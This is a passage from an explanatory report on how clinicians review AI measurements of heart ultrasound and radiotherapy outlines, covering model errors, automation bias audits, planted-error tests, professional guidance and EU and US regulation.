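The researchers then grouped similar videos and found that both models made unusually large errors on videos recorded with a contrast agent and on videos in which the view was poor, ambiguous or possibly mislabelled. On the contrast videos, the average error was 14.8 points for EchoNet and 8.3 points for PanEcho. Most of EchoNet's estimates for these videos fell between 50% and 70%, whatever the patient's measured LVEF. None of EchoNet's training videos used contrast, which probably explains why its average error was larger.

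Contrast can make an image easier for a person to read but harder for the software. Patients in the contrast group were more likely to be obese and had a lower average LVEF, so EchoNet produced normal-looking results for a group in which heart failure was relatively common.

Kabra and colleagues decided which estimates to withhold by comparing each new video with similar ones for which they already knew the model's error. If the model had done badly on those, the software classed the new estimate as risky. When this method used the internal features of EchoNet's video network, EchoNet's average error fell from 6.1 points to 5.6 with the riskiest 10% of examinations withheld, 5.2 with half withheld and 3.9 with 80% withheld. PanEcho's error fell from 5.8 points to 4.5 with 80% withheld, but barely changed with 10% withheld.

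A hospital would have to measure half its patients by hand to reduce EchoNet's average error by less than one point. Part of that reduction could come from the software keeping more patients with normal hearts, on whom both models do better. A hospital should therefore check the remaining errors among patients with low LVEF as well as the overall average.

The method relies on new errors resembling old ones, and Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss isolated failures. Zhu (2026) raises a related objection in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, that measuring how unusual an image is does not measure how likely the model is to fail on it. Software that relies on such measures may interrupt a clinician over an unusual image that it has segmented correctly and fail to flag a confident error on an ordinary-looking one.

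Zhu also argues that software should distinguish errors that a clinician can correct from those that no correction can fix. This distinction is useful in heart ultrasound. If an outline cuts through the cavity, the software should prompt the cardiologist to move the outline. If the view is foreshortened, the software should withhold the measurement and request another recording.

### Will clinicians follow the prompts?

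Even accurate warnings can make the work harder. In *Implementation of delineation error detection systems in time-critical radiotherapy* (2024), Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues watched a radiation oncologist and a radiotherapy technologist look for errors in AI outlines of organs in the head and neck. Both first checked each organ slice by slice, as they normally would, and then used software that put the slices most in need of attention first.

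The oncologist and the technologist both found the new slice order tiring and confusing. The oncologist said that "jumping between slices is not logical", because it disrupted the three-dimensional mental picture of the organ. The oncologist reviewed one organ in nearly the reverse of the suggested order, and the technologist repeatedly went back to checking neighbouring slices.

The clinicians could choose how much weight the software gave to the model's uncertainty, the radiation dose and a map of errors. The researchers had calculated the error map from the outlines used in the patients' treatment, so it was as accurate as their reference allowed, but they told the clinicians only that an automatic method had produced it. The technologist gave the error map no weight and the oncologist gave it 10%. Both gave at least half the weight to the dose, which they already understood and used in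 their work. An accurate warning may have little effect if clinicians have no reason to trust it.

The researchers then simulated the review of 42 patients, using published estimates of how long clinicians spend on a slice. Checking every slice and correcting the errors took about 17 minutes per patient. With a perfect error detector, the clinician could skip the slices without errors and finish in about 14 minutes. But if jumping between slices added four seconds to each slice, the review took more than 20 minutes. By these figures, an extra two seconds per slice would cancel the time saved.

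A small test of a newer tool also suggests that reviewers reject many suggestions. In *MISeg-Agent* (2026), software looked for likely errors in three-dimensional scans and suggested corrections. Three users reviewed 2.3% of the slices and rejected 67% of the suggestions. The user who accepted the largest share had the lowest average Dice coefficient, 0.925 compared with 0.947 and 0.957 for the others. Three people are too few to show that accepting more suggestions caused the worse result.

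The Delft experiment involved only two clinicians. Its main problem should be less serious in heart ultrasound, because a cardiologist checking LVEF has at most four outlined frames, and the software can mark a doubtful stretch of border without making her jump through a stack of slices. But she would still need to check the unmarked stretches, and since the review normally takes under a minute, she has little time to look at false alarms.

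## How should the check be designed, monitored and regulated?

A cardiologist can compare an outline with the image only if she can see the image. Kuo (2025), in *AI in medical imaging*, describes a retired chest physician in Taiwan who opened an X-ray and found a red dot over the area he wanted to examine. The dot marked a suspected abnormality, and he could not move, remove or dim it. Kuo argues that physicians should always have access to the raw image, should be able to remove any overlay, and should look at the image before seeing the AI's output. This is an opinion piece based on one anecdote, but the evidence for most advice about overlay design is not much stronger.

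| Feature | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A control that hides or fades the overlay | To show the border without a line on it | Recommended; no separate test |
| The bare image beside the overlay | To allow the same comparison without a click | Recommended; no separate test |
| Both measured frames and the moving loop | To expose inconsistent borders and badly chosen frames | Follows from how LVEF works; no separate test |
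| A measurement that updates with each edit | To show which parts of the border matter | Follows from how LVEF works; no separate test |
| The reader's own estimate before the AI's value | To weaken anchoring | Some evidence from mammography, none for heart outlines |

### What should the screen show?

In *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays*, Moturu, Komolafe and colleagues report a small study of whole-body MRI scans of children with an inherited cancer risk. They gave two radiologists software that coloured possible tumours red, with a slider to fade the colour anywhere between solid and invisible. The slider started at half strength. Each radiologist read 25 scans with the overlay and then 25 different scans without it.

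Both readers took longer on average with the overlay. One marked more suspicious places with it, and the other marked fewer. They always used the overlay first and read different scans without it, so the study can't separate the overlay's effect from practice or from differences between patients. Neither reader tried a fixed overlay for comparison, so the value of the slider itself is unknown.

Showing the bare image beside the overlay has an advantage over a "hide" button, because readers don't have to remember to press anything. In the mammography experiment with hand-drawn heatmaps, readers opened the heatmaps in most cases but kept them open for only 13% of the time. A busy cardiologist might use a "hide" button as little.

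For LVEF, the display should show the end-diastolic and end-systolic frames side by side, next to the moving loop, so that the cardiologist can check whether the border is consistent and whether the right frames were chosen.

If the LVEF updates during each edit, a reader who expects a value of about 55% might keep dragging until she gets that value. Software could reduce this temptation by recalculating only when she finishes an edit, and by keeping the original value on screen so she can see how far she has moved it.

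Having readers record their own estimate before they see the AI measurement is the most direct way to counter anchoring, but it protects only partly. In the Milan mammography study, radiologists who had already given a correct answer still changed it for the worse in about a third of cases after seeing a wrong AI recommendation without a heatmap. The recorded estimate makes such changes visible, and the software can prompt a second look when the estimate and the AI measurement are far apart.

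A visual estimate of LVEF is also too rough to reveal moderate errors. The less experienced cardiologists in the Tokushima study had a typical error of 7.5 points when they estimated by eye, so an AI error of five points would often pass unnoticed. Tracing the ventricle by hand before seeing the AI's outline would be a stronger check, but doing it for every patient would use up the time that the software saves. A department could instead trace a small random sample, which would also give it reference values that the AI had not influenced.

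### Signs of declining scrutiny

Reviewers may check carefully when the software is new and less carefully a year later. A department can watch for this by storing the AI's original outline and measuring how far it differs from the one the clinician approves.

*Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, by Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues, describes a pilot of this method at a cancer centre in Cyprus. In 2023 and 2024, four radiographers edited AI outlines of healthy organs in more than 400 patients. The researchers used surface Dice to compare the outlines before and after editing. A score of 1 means that the whole boundary stayed within the tolerance. Scores for 13 of 14 structures were higher than at commissioning (the evaluation before routine use), which suggests that the radiographers were editing less.

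The radiographers also differed from one another, and only one of the four corrected the brain outline about as much as at commissioning. In July 2024 the researchers showed the radiographers their interim results. One radiographer had been editing little, and over the next ten days that radiographer's average score fell from 0.95 to 0.66.

Doolan and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of reduced automation bias. It does suggest that feedback can change behaviour quickly. But a score of 0.66 means that about a third of the boundary had moved beyond the tolerance, and the pilot had no independent reference to show whether those edits were improvements. Someone who learns that she edits less than her colleagues may start moving borders that were already right. Ten days is also too short to know whether the change lasted.

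The comparison with commissioning also has a weakness, because the commissioning scores came from an earlier study in which staff may have drawn their outlines from scratch. Those scores would then have been lower, since people who edit an AI outline tend to stay close to it. Comparing colleagues who use the same software is therefore more informative, provided they had similar patients.

A larger audit in London shows how easily rising similarity between AI outlines and approved outlines can mislead. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) used a script to compare the two for 1,255 patients over 18 months. About 40 people edited the outlines. The average surface Dice rose from 0.87 to 0.97, and the share of outlines left unedited rose from 21.5% to 40%.

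Most of the rise in surface Dice had causes unrelated to attention:

- The department changed its own rule for outlining the top of the thigh bone to match the software's.
- Staff set the software to enlarge its spinal cord outline by 1 mm, because they found the original too tight.
- The manufacturer improved an outline of the heart and part of the pulmonary artery that had stopped too low.

Without those three structures, the average surface Dice hardly changed, but the share of unedited outlines still rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%. Staff may have stopped making small corrections. That would explain both results, because such corrections would barely change surface Dice at the audit's 3 mm tolerance.

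Staff said they had learned to leave an outline alone where a correction could not affect the treatment. Mason and colleagues could not tell how much of the change was deliberate and how much was automation bias, and thought it was probably a mixture. Results for individual users might have helped, but the script could not report them.

The audit also found that, in one two-month period, the software outlined only the lower part of the oesophagus in 5 of 11 patients. The department reported the fault to the manufacturer.

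A cardiology department that copied this method would need a different score. If the end-systolic outline were 2 mm too far inward all the way round, surface Dice with a 3 mm tolerance would still be a perfect 1, although the LVEF could be ten percentage points too high. The department should record how much each review changes the LVEF and the end-diastolic and end-systolic volumes, and break the results down by reader, image quality and software version.

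### Better software, sensible tolerance or automation bias?

Suppose the average change cardiologists make to the AI's LVEF falls from 3 points to 1.5 over a year. In the notation used earlier, the size of an edit is *ke*, where *e* is the AI's error and *k* is the share of it that the reviewer corrects. The edits would halve if a software update halved the errors, or if the errors stayed the same and the reviewers corrected half as much of each one.

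Reviewers may have good reason to correct less. A cardiologist who has learned that a small kink in the contour near the valve changes the LVEF by only half a percentage point is right to leave it. Her edits become smaller, but she still corrects the errors that matter.

A department can tell these explanations apart by planting errors in some of the outlines, as the OSAIRIS team did in Cambridge. It then knows *e* and can measure *k* directly. The test needs some errors that would change the LVEF substantially and others that look untidy but barely affect it.

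| Why routine edits have become smaller | Correction of harmful planted errors | Correction of harmless planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Sensible tolerance | Unchanged | Falls |
| Automation bias | Falls | Probably falls |

For heart ultrasound, a department could take stored examinations with carefully checked outlines and move the side walls of the outlines inward by 2 mm at end-systole. It would add these examinations to a reader's ordinary list and record how much of each error she corrects, not only whether she notices it. Staff should know that these tests happen but not when, and the system has to keep the altered values out of real patients' records.

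Estimating a reader's catch rate from planted errors takes a long time. If she catches 15 of 20, her catch rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. With 100 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval narrows to about 66% to 82%. A reader who reviews 100 outlines a week, one of them with a planted error, would need 20 weeks to encounter 20. Planting errors more often would shorten the test but might make her more watchful than usual. A department can get a usable figure sooner by pooling its readers' results, but the pooled figure won't show the differences between them.

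Planted errors also measure only the reviewers' performance. To check whether the software has changed, the department can rerun it on a fixed set of old images and compare the new outlines with the earlier ones.

### What professional bodies recommend

The Royal College of Radiologists includes most of these measures in its 2024 guidance for radiotherapy. It lists deliberately introducing errors as a way to assess bias, but does not say how often to do this or set a pass mark. It also recommends re-testing the software on a library of local images at least once a year and after any change to the scanning system.

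The College recommends testing the software on at least 20 local cases for each type of treatment, including some with unusual anatomy, before routine use. It acknowledges that such a test can miss rare failures. If the software fails badly in 1% of patients, 20 randomly chosen cases would include no failures about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). The College therefore relies on clinicians to find these failures by eye during daily work.

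The College says reviewers should check each structure on every slice and in all three planes, starting with those where an error would most affect the dose. They should have protected time for this, with more for cases the software is known to handle badly. The College warns that smooth outlines of the right general shape can make errors hard to see and encourage reviewers to anchor on them. It also describes "review fatigue", in which a fault slowly becomes more common but staff get used to it and don't report it.

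The College says that checking an AI outline is a different skill from drawing one, and that staff need training in both. It suggests keeping a collection of faulty AI outlines for new reviewers to practise on, and having experienced staff draw some cases by hand so that they don't lose the ability. Departments should also archive the software's original output, because files can lose the record of which version produced them when they move between systems.

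Chupetlovska and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics in 2025, recommend tracking both the Dice coefficient and the time radiologists spend on adjustments. They warn that automation bias may be the cause if the Dice coefficient rises and the time falls while the AI model stays the same. Easier cases, a change in local practice or sensible tolerance of minor errors could produce the same pattern, so it justifies a test with planted errors but doesn't prove automation bias.

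### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias (which the article names explicitly), interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Software that measures LVEF would normally count as high-risk, because it is a medical device that an independent body has to assess before sale.

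These requirements do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk AI in medical devices and other regulated products take effect on 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. It also allows the European Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where product legislation already provides equivalent protection.

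Article 14 may never apply to medical devices in this form. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt them from the AI Act's high-risk requirements as part of a reform of medical device law, while keeping the power to introduce specific rules later. When members of the European Parliament considered a similar change to the AI Act in early 2026, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful obligations.

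The July 2026 law left medical devices under both sets of rules. The industry body MedTech Europe welcomed the delay but still has concerns about how the two sets of rules fit together, and sees the device reform as a chance to address them (*AI Digital Health Newsletter*). The Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on that reform in early December 2026 (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*). Its text largely retains the Commission's proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), but the reform is not yet law.

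Even if Article 14 applies, it sets no minimum share of errors that users must catch and does not expressly require a test with planted errors. A regulator could reasonably argue that showing oversight to be effective requires some evidence of this kind. Technical standards could settle the matter, but most are late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research.

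The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this question through guidance, which is not legally binding. In principles published in 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators told developers to focus on how well the human and the AI perform together, instead of testing only the model. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends that manufacturers watch representative users carry out "critical tasks", in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also covers usability testing.

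A manufacturer could treat noticing a bad outline as a critical task and test users on outlines with known errors, but none of these FDA documents sets a detection rate that users have to reach. European or US approval doesn't show that anyone has measured how often users catch a wrong outline, so a hospital should ask the manufacturer for any test results.

### Who is responsible for an error that the reviewer misses?

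The Royal College of Radiologists says that in radiotherapy, the professional who approves an AI outline is ultimately responsible for its use. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence approved nine outlining products in 2023 on the condition that a healthcare professional reviews the outlines before anyone uses them.

Relying on clinicians makes sense because they know the patient's history, can recognise unusual anatomy, and can reject an outline that fails in a way no developer anticipated. The College regards their review as the only method that can detect one-off failures. A named person who must approve each outline also has a strong reason to look at it.

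Many clinicians are comfortable with this role. In the interviews mentioned earlier, which Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues report in *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (2026), English radiotherapy staff saw the software as a rather inept assistant whose work they could easily judge. One oncologist estimated that about 75% of outlines needed no changes and about 2% were so bad that the reviewer had to start again. The researchers argue that outlines avoid the opacity of other medical AI because clinicians can assess them "at face value".

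But the staff interviewed could only describe errors they had noticed, such as a thigh bone outlined outside the body, or left and right organs swapped in patients lying face down. They could not have reported a 3 mm shift that they missed. Their confidence from catching absurd errors is therefore weak evidence of how well they catch plausible ones.

The interviews also suggest that responsibility can become less clear when several people check the same outline. Radiographers, dosimetrists and clinical scientists deferred to the oncologist who would review it later. If the oncologist assumes that a colleague has dealt with the errors, the second check may add little protection for the patient.

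Critics of this reliance on review usually want to keep the clinician, but making clinicians responsible for errors does not help them see those errors. A brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the clinician who reviews AI output the "final filter". It warns that this arrangement assumes people review consistently, which they do not always do, especially when the software is rarely wrong or they are short of time.

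The disagreement matters most for the safety case, the evidence and argument that a product is safe enough to use. If a manufacturer assumes that clinician review reduces the number of serious errors tenfold, reviewers would have to catch 90% of them. At the rates in the OSAIRIS test, 72% and 81%, review would reduce the number only about fourfold or fivefold. If reviewers left 70% of each error in place, as in Essen, there would be about as many errors as before, each only 30% smaller.

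The manufacturer should have to show how much protection review provides when errors are realistic and users have only as much time as they do in practice. If the protection is poor, the manufacturer can improve the software, withhold more of the doubtful measurements or limit the product to images on which it works well. The hospital is responsible for giving reviewers enough time and for noticing when their scrutiny declines. A cardiologist can fairly be held responsible for approving an outline that plainly cuts through the cavity, but not solely responsible for a wrong scale setting that the overlay could not reveal, or for an LVEF that the software did not calculate from the outline she checked.
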